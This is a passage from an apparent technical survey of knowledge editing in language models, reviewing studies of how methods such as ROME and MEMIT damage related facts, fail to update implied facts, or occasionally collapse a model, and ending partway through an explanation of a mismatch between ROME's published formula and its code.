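While Nishi and colleagues examined damage to a whole structure, Takahashi and colleagues studied which individual facts an edit damages. Their invented world has 200 entities and 50 relations, each with five interchangeable names, and every sentence consists of three tokens: subject, relation and object. They built two versions of this world. In the even graph, any two entities are equally likely to be connected, so all have a similar number of connections. In the hub graph, a few entities have very many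 connections and most have few.

The researchers trained models with the GPT-2 design and 6, 12 or 24 layers on a fifth of the possible sentences. The models then answered at least 99 percent of all questions correctly, including those with name combinations that were absent from the training text. Causal tracing pointed to the first feed-forward layer, so the researchers applied ROME there. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model ranked the new answer first, both for the edited question and for one that used another name for the relation, and the percentage in which it still answered questions about other facts correctly.

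| Graph | Layers | Edited fact | Reworded relation | Same relation, other subject | Same subject, other relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | 6 | 98.2 | 95.1 | 100.0 | 57.2 |
| even | 12 | 99.1 | 45.2 | 99.8 | 39.6 |
| even | 24 | 99.7 | 17.3 | 99.1 | 35.9 |
| hub | 6 | 100.0 | 76.6 | 99.9 | 47.6 |
| hub | 12 | 98.8 | 72.3 | 99.9 | 24.8 |
| hub | 24 | 95.1 | 75.9 | 99.8 | 16.5 |

Facts about other subjects were almost untouched, while most facts about the edited subject broke in five of the six models. The design makes this pattern as strong as possible. The subject is the first token and the edit is in the first layer, so questions that use the same name for the subject have identical keys, and p is exactly 1.

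After an edit, the 12-layer model on the hub graph gave neither the old answer nor the edit's new object for more than half of the facts about the same subject. The old answer was still more probable than the new object for 82 percent of these facts, but it was the top answer for only 25 percent.

The size of the shift does not fully explain which facts break. Takahashi and colleagues measured how far the edit shifted the layer's output for different facts. In the 6-layer model on the even graph, the shift averaged 19.2 for facts with the same subject and 3.8 for facts with the same relation but a different subject. In the 24-layer model on the hub graph, the averages were much closer, at 5.9 and 4.7, yet nearly all the facts about other subjects survived. Their survival must therefore depend on the direction of the shift or on how later layers responded to it.

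The extra damage from editing well-connected subjects was clear only on the hub graph, where the rank correlation between a subject's number of connections and the model's loss of accuracy was 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94 for the three model sizes. On the even graph it was between 0.26 and 0.33. At least part of this difference is arithmetic, because if an edit breaks half of the facts about a subject, a hub with 60 facts loses 30 and a minor entity with 4 loses 2, though the proportion is the same. Entities in the even graph have similar numbers of facts, which leaves little room for such a correlation. The absolute loss still matters to someone choosing which facts to edit, but the correlation is weak evidence that hubs are more tightly bound into the model.

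Among facts about the edited subject, those with relations similar to the edited one were more likely to break. Broken facts had a higher average similarity than intact ones in all six models, for example 0.59 against 0.49 in the 6-layer model on the even graph. Takahashi and colleagues also suggest that a fact is more fragile when its answer lies in a crowded part of the model's internal space, where a small shift could lead to a different answer. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference between broken and intact facts was clear only in the 24-layer model on the hub graph (0.48 against 0.40), was tiny in four others, and was reversed in the sixth.

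### Facts that should have changed

Besides damaging facts that should stay the same, an edit can fail to update facts that should change with it. Iofinova and Alistarh trained models with 31 million parameters on up to 170,000 invented subjects. In one of their invented worlds, two relations always had matching values, so the second could be inferred from the first. Editing the first with ROME always worked, but the second changed with it only 90 percent of the time.

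Another of the invented worlds contained chains of facts, such as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and therefore "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing Mary's employer with either ROME or fine-tuning almost never changed where she lived. The model had apparently stored many of the homes as separate facts instead of deriving them from the employer's location, so editing the employer did not update them. Deriving the homes would have taken almost no extra room, but the model could hold only about 80,000 subjects in this world, compared with 120,000 in a world without chains.

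In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by keeping the editing method fixed and varying how models stored their facts. They invented 1,000 families of ten people and trained 27 models of 206 million parameters, using different strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For half of the families, the training text did not state who anyone's parents were, though the other facts implied it. All the models learned the training text perfectly, but only some of those with strong weight decay could work out the missing parents.

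In a model that could do this, a simple rule recovered family relations from the internal states. Each relation has a matrix M, and the score sᵀMo is high when the person with vector o has that relation to the person with vector s. Transposing the matrix for "husband" gave a working matrix for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for two relations gave a matrix for the combined relation. Kim and colleagues call this a bilinear structure.

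They then changed a woman's husband by fine-tuning one feed-forward matrix. The direct edit nearly always worked, with or without the structure. Models that had the structure usually also gave the new husband a wife and children, and they preserved unrelated facts better. Models without it almost never updated the related facts. Across the models, the accuracy of the bilinear rule explained 94 percent of the variation in how well edits spread. This is good evidence that side effects depend on how a model stores its facts as well as on the editing tool. It also complicates the idea that close ties between facts cause damage, because the models with better-organized connections had less damage.

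### How much should a new fact change?

In these family trees, the consequences of an edit follow logically, whereas most real consequences are only probable. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) built a test for probable consequences in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. They drew people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database, and made some properties depend on others, so that where someone studied affects their likely occupation and where they were born affects their likely citizenship. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens from 100,000 facts, added some deliberately false sentences, and trained a model of 83 million parameters on it.

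They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus, as a standard for how a rational agent would change its beliefs. It treats an edit as new evidence, strong enough to raise the new fact's probability to at least 95 percent, and works out the effect on a dependent fact by averaging over the possibilities:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an edit raises the probability that someone attended school A to 0.95 and leaves 0.05 for school B. If 60 percent of A's students and 10 percent of B's become politicians, the probability that this person is a politician should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575.

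Hase and colleagues edited the language model with a rank-one form of fine-tuning that closely resembles ROME. Every edit succeeded on its own prompt. When the Bayesian model changed its answer to a dependent question, the edited language model gave the same new answer only 1 percent of the time. The average gap between the two models' probabilities for these dependent facts rose from 0.34 before the edit to 0.59 after it. One edit changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model did not make that change.

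The standard is open to question. The formula predicts a person's occupation from their school alone, without using the sentences in the corpus that directly state it. Someone who had read several times that Coates was a producer would not usually stop believing it on learning that she went to a different university. The 1 percent therefore shows that the edited model departs from this formula, but it is less clear that keeping the old occupation was a mistake. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models would also have been reasonable choices.

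They also raise a deeper objection, that for many edits nobody can say what ought to follow. Philosophers have worked for decades on how a rational agent should revise its beliefs without agreeing on a theory. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American, Canadian, or something else, and the edit does not specify which. If it learns that the moon is made of cheese, that has consequences for the history of the solar system and of the Apollo missions, and no one could list them all. Even probable consequences are hard to label. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but experts may disagree about how much.

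A typical edit also lacks context, because the editing method usually receives only the prompt and the new answer. An edit that places the Space Needle in London, for example, usually doesn't specify the source of the claim or whether the tower moved there or was always there. The lack of context may make edits less effective too. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that models learned new facts less well from bare statements than from stories that explained them.

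Hase and colleagues also doubt that a language model has a single set of beliefs to revise. It may instead imitate many authors, in which case it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. Because a model is trained to predict a fixed body of text, there is little reason to expect a few more steps of the same training to make it revise its beliefs rationally.

This matters for the study of side effects because we can call a change unwanted only if we know which changes are wanted. Most tests assume that moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome should not change the model's answer about who designed it. But if the tower had always stood in Rome, an Italian might well have designed it. This objection doesn't apply to all damage, since the losses on Nishi and colleagues' unrelated rings would be unwanted under any theory of belief.

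### From invented worlds to large models

The damage from one edit varies widely across the small-model experiments. In Nishi and colleagues' invented world, a ROME edit at distance 2 lowered the score on unrelated facts by 67 points. In Takahashi and colleagues' world, at least 99 percent of the facts about other subjects stayed intact. In Hase and colleagues' world, accuracy on other subjects fell by about one point at most, and correcting errors did almost no harm. These results vary too widely to be a good guide to how much damage to expect in a large model.

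Nishi and colleagues' model is the outlier, and it also had very few dimensions for the number of entities it stored. Its hidden states have 24 dimensions. If its feed-forward layers have the usual fourfold expansion, the keys for 2,048 entities share 96 dimensions. Abdulla and colleagues' limit then implies that the squared overlaps between one key and all the others add up to at least 20 on average. Large models store far more entities but also have thousands of dimensions per key. GPT-J's loss of about four points on neighbouring subjects after one ROME edit is much closer to the milder results. The results for months and cities still suggest that editing distorts internal structure in larger models, though the effect of distance was small for cities.

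The finding that damage concentrates on the edited subject is more likely to carry over to large models, because it follows from ROME using a key that ignores the relation. Takahashi and colleagues tested only ROME, with one-token names. With longer names and edits in later layers, the keys for different facts about a subject would overlap heavily but not exactly. Tests of related facts in large models measure the size of the effect more directly.

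The missing consequences are harder to extrapolate to large models. Hase and colleagues' model never learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, and they expect a larger model might do better. Kim and colleagues do not know whether large models trained on ordinary text have a bilinear structure, and they doubt that one structure covers everything such a model stores. If they are right, the same editing method could spread a change correctly through one area of knowledge and fail in another.

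## What happens to related facts after one edit

An edit can fail outside its own prompt by leaving facts that follow from the new one unchanged or by altering unrelated facts. If an edit changes the footballer Lionel Messi's team from one in Paris to one in Miami, the model should name a different league for him but the same nationality. The two failures need separate tests. For large models, researchers usually take the expected consequences from Wikidata.

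### Facts that should change

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built an early test of both failures, called RippleEdits. They give its size as about 5,000 edits, although the groups they list add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent changes to Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about random entities and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and six kinds of question follow:

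- Logical generalization: Carminowe's sibling should now be Prince, because the relation runs both ways.
- Compositionality I: the professions of Prince's siblings should now include Carminowe's.
- Compositionality II: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should include Carminowe, because Prince founded it.
- Subject aliasing: "Prince Roger Nelson" should have the new sibling too.
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling.
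- Relation specificity: Prince's mother should stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions whose original answers the model had known. The table shows the percentage of these questions that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, averaged over the three groups of edits.

| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
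|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

Edited models did much better on questions that used another name for the subject, answering at least 86.8 percent correctly in every setting. Larger models also did better than smaller ones after ROME edits.

Edits to facts about popular entities were harder to generalize. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 percent on logical generalization for random entities and 5.5 percent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an edit to a popular entity affects more related facts. Another possibility is that the model has stored many of those related facts separately, as in Iofinova and Alistarh's invented worlds.

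When an edited model answered wrongly, it often gave something other than the original answer. Among 200 failures of ROME on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 20.5 percent gave the original answer, 45 percent gave a non-answer such as "unknown", and the rest gave a wrong or unrelated answer. Some of these failures were on questions where the original answer was still correct, so the share giving the original answer must have been somewhat higher than 20.5 percent among facts that should have changed.

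Cohen and colleagues got the best results by leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact before the question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". Averaged over the three groups, this beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. For popular entities, LLaMA scored 57.2 percent on logical generalization with the sentence and 22.0 percent after ROME. LLaMA could evidently infer many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt, but not when an editing method had written it into the weights.

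*MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a second test from the same year, uses longer chains of reasoning, with questions that need two to four facts in a row. In one example, two edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The model should now answer "Beijing" when asked for the city where the employer of the film's creator has its headquarters, because Watt worked for the university. Zhong and colleagues kept only chains whose individual facts GPT-J could recall, and counted a case as right if the model correctly answered any of three wordings of the question. The table gives GPT-J's results in percent, with up to four edits per case.

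| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chain answered directly | Chain answered with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| unedited, old answers | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| fine-tuning with a limit | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The unedited model answered about 40 percent of the questions that required chaining facts together, so an edited model was unlikely to do much better. When it wrote out its steps, a model edited with ROME answered half as many.

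The written steps probably helped because the model forms ROME's key when it processes the subject's name. The question about *WALL-E* never names the University of Glasgow, so the model does not form the key that retrieves the edited location unless it writes out the name as an intermediate answer. The written steps had a similar effect for real changes of office holder, raising ROME from 0.3 percent to 11.3 percent. A question about the British prime minister's spouse, for example, need not contain the words "United Kingdom", the subject of the edit.

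Zhong and colleagues also tried keeping the edits outside the model, as text. Their method, MeLLo, has the model split a question into smaller ones and answer each provisionally. It then retrieves the most similar edit from a list, and the model changes its answer if the two conflict. GPT-J answered 38.9 percent of the chains when the list held the edits for one case at a time, close to its score before editing, but 14.2 percent when the list held the edits for 3,000 cases. They corrected this 3,000-case set in 2024 because some of its edits conflicted with each other.

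These early tests used models that are now very old, but the basic result held for newer ones. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct one fact at a time, using the popular entities from RippleEdits. The model got 18.6 percent of the logical generalization questions right after MEMIT edits and 23.7 percent after edits with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. LoRA does not use ROME's key, so a poor choice of key cannot be the only reason that the consequences of an edit fail to follow.

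ChainEdit first works out what else an edit should change, then makes those changes as extra edits. Dong and colleagues searched Wikidata for patterns between relations and found 3,120 candidate rules, such as that a person's mother is their father's spouse. They kept the rules that the language model classified as generally true. When an edit gives someone a new father, ChainEdit queries the model for that man's spouse, then edits in the new mother along with the new father. This raised logical generalization to 58.7 percent with MEMIT and 65.7 percent with LoRA. The improvement comes from inserting the consequences as edits, so it does not show that changing one fact changes the others. Some rules also don't determine which fact should change. For example, if an edit gives someone a new sibling, either person's father might need to change.

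Dong and colleagues raise a fair objection to RippleEdits. A model may reason correctly from an edit and still get no credit if, for example, it places a university in a different city from the one in Wikidata. Cohen and colleagues tried to filter out such cases by first checking that the model could correctly recall the other facts a question required, but some low scores may still come from mismatches with Wikidata on those facts.

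### Facts that should stay the same

After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL correctly answered only 37.6 percent of the relation specificity questions in RippleEdits, which ask about the edited subject's other properties. It had answered all of them correctly before the edit. Results on CounterFact had suggested far less damage, partly because its neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject.

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to change the Louvre's location to Rome in a small GPT-2 model. Mentioning the Louvre then led the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican". They called edited facts that have this effect "loud facts", and built a test, CounterFact+, by placing the edited statement before each of CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. For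 example, the model should still complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is" with "French".

On GPT-J, this change lowered ROME's specificity from 79 to 33 percent and MEMIT's from 82 to 40 percent. The unedited model also fell, from 83 to 63 percent, because a sentence that contains "English" makes "English" a more likely answer to the next question. The gap between the edited and unedited models is therefore a fairer measure of damage. It grew from 4 to 30 points for ROME and from 1 to 23 for MEMIT. For fine-tuning with a limit, it grew only from 4 to 9, but that method generalizes less well to reworded prompts.

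Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities of all possible next words before and after an edit, to catch changes to words other than the old and new objects. For ROME on GPT-J, this divergence was about five times as large on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, traced how this spillover reaches the answer. They edited 1,683 facts into GPT-J, one at a time. In one test, they asked the model about another property of the same subject, such as the colour of the Eiffel Tower after an edit to its location. In another, they repeated the CounterFact+ design. The model passed a question if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the edit's new object. The table gives the average probability of the new object on the edited prompt,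 followed by the percentage of questions the model passed.

| Method | Probability of new object | Same subject, other property | Other subject, after the edited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 | 79.7 | 62.0 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 11.9 | 30.4 |
| MEMIT | 96.8 | 17.4 | 30.6 |
| PMET | 91.0 | 27.7 | 39.8 |

With all three editing methods, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the right answer in more than half of the cases on both tests. After ROME edits, the new object had an average probability of 48.4 percent on questions about other properties of the subject, compared with 3.3 percent for the right answer. For example, a model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in New York would tend to answer "New York" when asked what colour the tower is.

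One possible reason, suggested by the first column, is that edits make the new answer far more probable than ordinary facts. Before editing, GPT-J gave the right answers to CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts an average probability of about 6 percent, while an edit raises the new answer's probability to more than 90 percent. Among these three methods, those that raise it more also do more damage to the subject's other properties. Three methods are too few to establish a rule, but an editing method that stopped at a more ordinary probability might do less harm.

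Wang and colleagues copied parts of the edited model's computation into the original model. The total loss in the probability of the right answer was 5.26 percentage points. Copying the feed-forward outputs of six neighbouring layers lowered the probability by up to 4.59 points, and copying six layers of attention outputs lowered it by up to 3.74. They also compared how the two models distributed attention over the prompt. The more an edit increased attention to the last token of the edited subject, the more probable the new object became in answer to unrelated questions. Using the most affected attention head in each layer, the correlation was 0.55 on the CounterFact+ design and 0.53 on questions about the same subject.

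When ten consecutive layers of the edited model were given the original model's attention weights, the probability of the new object fell by 54 percent on one test and by 90 percent on the other. Attention therefore plays an important part in how the edit causes wrong answers. The problem starts in the feed-forward matrix that ROME changes, since ROME leaves the attention parameters alone. The new value ROME writes evidently attracts more attention than the old one did.

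Based on this finding, Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the search for the new value to keep the most affected attention heads close to their original behaviour. Compared with the same editing methods without the penalty, scores rose by up to 131 percent on one specificity test and 296 percent on the other, and edit success hardly fell. Since the penalty changes only the editing procedure, much of the original damage must have come from that procedure.

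An edit can also damage an earlier edit. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces S2RKE, a dataset of 22,064 facts about 4,503 subjects. It has an average of 4.9 facts per subject, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact, so researchers can test several edits to one person or place. In the paper's illustration, an editor changes the basketball player LeBron James's team from the Lakers to the Warriors, then changes his citizenship. The model then gives the new citizenship correctly but gets the team wrong.

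Researchers compared series of edits in which the first and last edits concerned the same subject with series in which they concerned different subjects, repeating each test 30 times. With ROME, MEMIT and PMET, the first edit scored much lower when the last one had the same subject. Other methods, including MEND and fine-tuning, showed little difference, but their edits were also less effective to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

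ROME's formula explains why a second edit about the same subject can overwrite the first. When Duan and colleagues edited pairs of facts about one subject into GPT-J, the cosine similarity between the two keys was close to 1. If the keys are identical, the second edit replaces the value that the first edit assigned to that key, and the search for the new value does not require it to preserve the first answer. ChainEdit ran into the same problem because the consequences it writes into the model often concern the original subject. With MEMIT on Llama 3, these extra edits lowered reliability from 99.8 to 90.0 percent, while a version of MEMIT designed for facts with a shared subject kept it at 98.2 percent.

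### Predicting which facts will move

If researchers could predict spillover, they could check the facts most at risk, or protect them during the edit. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a score called GradSim. For each of two facts, they compute the gradient g, which lists how the model's loss on that fact's answer changes with every weight. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

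GradSim(A, B) = g_A · g_B / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖)

A small training step on fact A changes the weights by −ηg_A, where η is the step size and g_A is the gradient of the loss on A. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on fact B by −η(g_A · g_B), where g_B is the gradient of the loss on B. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning A also makes B's answer more probable, and if they are perpendicular, the probability of B's answer hardly changes. Locate-and-edit methods do not take ordinary training steps, so GradSim can only approximate their effects.

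Qin and colleagues found a correlation of up to 0.85 between GradSim and how well an edit carried over to facts that should change with it, but no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same. GradSim therefore helps predict which consequences of an edit will follow, but not which unrelated facts the edit will damage. The paper's explanation of failures on negated statements is also unclear, because it attributes them to low similarity in one place and reports very high similarity in another.

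Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, proposed a simpler score, CLaRE, which needs no gradients. They run the model on each fact's prompt and take the hidden state at the subject's last token, in the last layer that causal tracing links to facts. The score for two facts is the cosine similarity between their hidden states. In Llama 3, each fact's hidden state takes about 16 kilobytes to store, compared with 32 gigabytes for a full gradient, so the method can compare thousands of facts.

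Baser and colleagues tested both scores on 1,000 pairs of facts per model, editing one fact in each pair and measuring the change in the other. The table shows the range of rank correlations across five editing methods. The last two columns use the change in the model's scores for every possible next token.

| Model | GradSim, original answer's probability | CLaRE, original answer's probability | GradSim, all outputs | CLaRE, all outputs |
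|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

CLaRE did better in every comparison, but its correlations would probably be lower for ordinary pairs of facts. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of output changes, and a wider range usually raises a correlation. A second analysis, described as using the same pairs and edits, gives correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3's outputs. A changed output is also not necessarily wrong.

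Researchers used CLaRE, which compares a model's hidden states for different facts, to map 11,427 facts and link every pair with a similarity above 0.7. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship was linked to 1,257 other facts. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9 percent of its links joined facts about different subjects. Editing one fact may therefore affect facts about many other subjects. However, some links could come from similar wording, because the hidden state also reflects the words before the subject and many prompts share a format.

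The interference formula helps explain CLaRE's success. The model computes the edited layer's key from nearly the same hidden state that CLaRE compares, so similar states usually produce overlapping keys. The correlations support the formula's basic prediction that an edit changes the output most for facts whose keys resemble the edited fact's key.

Together with the earlier tests, this suggests that whether an edit changes a related fact depends more on shared vectors than on logic. Another name for Prince probably leads to a similar internal state, and the edit usually carries over to it. A question about the Eiffel Tower's colour shares the tower's key, so its answer changes when it should not. An edit that names a new prime minister also implies who the prime minister's spouse is, but a question about the spouse may never produce the edited key. LLaMA drew many more of the right conclusions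 when the new fact was in the prompt, so the limit applies to stored facts rather than to the model's reasoning in general.

### Editing a whole neighbourhood of facts

If related facts share vectors, an editing method might do better to choose all their new values together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first tests five existing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5 percent of the facts that should change did so correctly, while 64.7 percent of the facts that should stay the same were lost. AlphaEdit changed more facts correctly than ROME (66.8 against 60.5 percent) but also lost more of the facts that should stay (71.2 against 65.9 percent). GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to spread an edit, did best on both measures, with 68.2 percent changed correctly and 54.5 percent lost.

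Huang and colleagues found that losses were higher when the keys of the facts to preserve were close to the edited key or to each other. Wanted changes were most common when the keys were moderately close, and less common when the keys were very close but the facts needed different answers. In most methods, wanted changes were also more common when training on the facts moved the weights in similar ways, but this similarity was only weakly related to losses. This agrees with Qin and colleagues' finding that GradSim predicts wanted changes but not damage. Huang and colleagues note that all these patterns are correlations.

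Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), uses logical rules to list facts that should change with the edit, and also collects facts to preserve. It then searches for all the new values vᵢ at once by minimizing

Σᵢ [−log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α(1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖²] + β Σᵢ<ⱼ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term makes each new answer oᵢ probable. The second keeps each new value close to the current output, and is stronger when dᵢ is high. Here dᵢ is the greatest cosine similarity between key kᵢ and the key of any fact to preserve. The last term pulls two new values together, with a weight sᵢⱼ that grows as their keys get closer. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

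Both penalties have a simple mathematical basis. After an exact edit, vᵢ − vⱼ = W′(kᵢ − kⱼ), so two nearly identical keys can return very different values only if the new matrix W′ greatly magnifies some direction. For preserved facts, suppose the update Δ leaves one key's output unchanged and never stretches a vector by more than a factor B. Then Δ can act only on the part of kᵢ that is perpendicular to the preserved key, which gives

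‖Δkᵢ‖ ≤ B‖kᵢ‖√(1 − dᵢ²)

When two keys have a similarity of 0.99, the output for kᵢ can move at most 14 percent as far as it could if the keys were perpendicular. An editor that works on one matrix therefore has difficulty changing one fact while preserving another when the model gives them almost the same key.

Before making an edit, JNO also checks whether the planned values would produce the intended answers, and rejects the request if they would not. The table gives results in percent for Llama 3 8B after 839 requests from RippleEdits, applied in successive groups of ten. SAKE is another recent editing method.

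| Method | Edited prompt | Logical generalization | Multi-step questions | Relation specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| SAKE | 99.1 | 62.5 | 49.3 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| JNO without the check | 98.9 | 66.4 | 52.5 | 66.5 | 57.2 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

Every method here received the neighbouring facts as well as the edit, which probably explains why even ROME scored far above the roughly 20 percent that Dong and colleagues measured for single edits. Removing the penalty that limits how far values move lowered relation specificity from 72.4 to 56.1 percent, while removing the penalty that pulls values together lowered logical generalization from 72.1 to 61.2 percent.

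Better planning therefore reduces both failures in the same model, which counts against the view that they are determined by how the model stores its facts. But JNO still got more than a quarter of the relation specificity questions wrong, and it needs a list of related facts before it can start. Huang and colleagues checked a sample of these lists by hand or with a judging prompt and found no errors in 92.5 percent of the lists for RippleEdits.

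The check rejected only 3.7 percent of the requests, about 31 of the 839, but raised logical generalization by 5.7 points over the full set. A rejected request leaves its own facts unedited, so the gain must have come mainly from other requests. Most likely, a few bad edits had damaged the answers to many of the others.

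## Single edits that break a whole model

A single ROME edit usually lowers a model's score on neighbouring facts by a few points. Early in 2024, researchers found that a few edits do far more damage and leave the model unable to write a sentence. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) were writing one fact after another into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J when the models' scores suddenly collapsed. They then made the fact that triggered the collapse the first edit to a fresh copy. That copy broke too, which showed that the earlier edits had not caused the collapse. They called these disabling edits, and found that on average they moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits.

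### Perplexity as an alarm

Running benchmarks after every edit takes too long, so Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, proposed a quicker check called perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

If a model gives every actual next token a probability of 1/50, its perplexity is 50. A model that gave the same probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 50,000.

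Yang and colleagues collected 10,000 English sentences from web pages, news, books and Wikipedia to measure perplexity, and used 50 of them for rapid checks. To test whether rising perplexity signals collapse, they edited each of three models to produce versions at 23 different levels of perplexity, then ran benchmarks on each version. Scores fell as perplexity rose and were close to guessing at a perplexity of 1,000, which they chose as the threshold for collapse.

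They then applied every CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of each model. ROME pushed perplexity past the threshold 77 times in GPT-2 XL, 85 times in GPT-J and 21 times in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is less than 0.4 percent of edits for each model. MEMIT, MEND and fine-tuning with a limit never did. The table shows the worst case for each model. PIQA questions have two options and HellaSwag questions have four, while in LAMBADA the model must predict the last word of a passage. Scores are percentages.

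| Model | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guessing | – | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 68 | 70.8 | 40.0 | 44.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, one edit | 179,838 | 52.7 | 25.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 50 | 75.4 | 49.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-J, one edit | 184,391 | 51.9 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2, unedited | 37 | 78.5 | 57.1 | 68.1 |
| Llama 2, one edit | 7,751 | 50.9 | 26.1 | 0.1 |

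The two GPT models had become worse than uniform guessing on at least some of the sentences.

Earlier studies missed these cases partly because they reported averages, which 77 failures in 21,919 edits barely change. The usual scores can also fail to reveal a collapse in an individual model. After an edit that attributed Apple's program Motion to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL had a perfect locality score, but its perplexity was 6,275 and its PIQA score was near chance. An edit that placed Vanderbilt University in Toronto had the opposite result, with a locality score of zero and a normal perplexity of 68. Perplexity is therefore useful for detecting general breakdown, but it cannot replace tests of related facts.

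### One-word subjects at the start of a prompt

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject of nearly every destructive edit was a single common word at the start of the prompt, as in "Canada is a part of the" or "Minecraft, created by". In Llama 2, the subjects were usually names that ended in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr."

Yang and colleagues used the first pattern to find more cases. They had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 false statements about well-known one-word subjects, then used ROME to write each one into GPT-2 XL. About a third of these edits (469) pushed the model past the threshold, roughly a hundred times the rate in CounterFact. The pattern does not guarantee collapse, perhaps partly because the model splits some common words into several tokens.

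The first explanations were about how models store facts. Gupta and colleagues called disabling edits a fundamental limitation of ROME. They suggested that a fact is stored across several layers, so forcing the whole change into one layer, as ROME does, could make the model unstable, and that this was why MEMIT avoided such edits. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *WilKE*, argued that the facts behind these failures are not stored in the layer ROME edits. Causal tracing on such facts in GPT-2 XL pointed to the first five layers, and editing certain other layers avoided the sudden jump in the weights. If they were right, a collapse would be evidence about where a model stores a fact.

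However, the cases they list fit the other pattern. Nine of the eleven edits for GPT-2 XL, and all nine for GPT-J, have a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. It is hard to see why a word's position in a sentence should determine where the model stores information about it.

### Two keys where the formula has one

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found the cause. They looked for a reason for the huge updates in ROME's derivation, found none, and turned to the original code. The published formula uses only k∗, the key averaged over random prefixes. The code also used a second key, k⁰, which comes from the prompt without any prefix:

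published: Δ = (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

in the code: Δ = (v∗ − Wk⁰)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k⁰)

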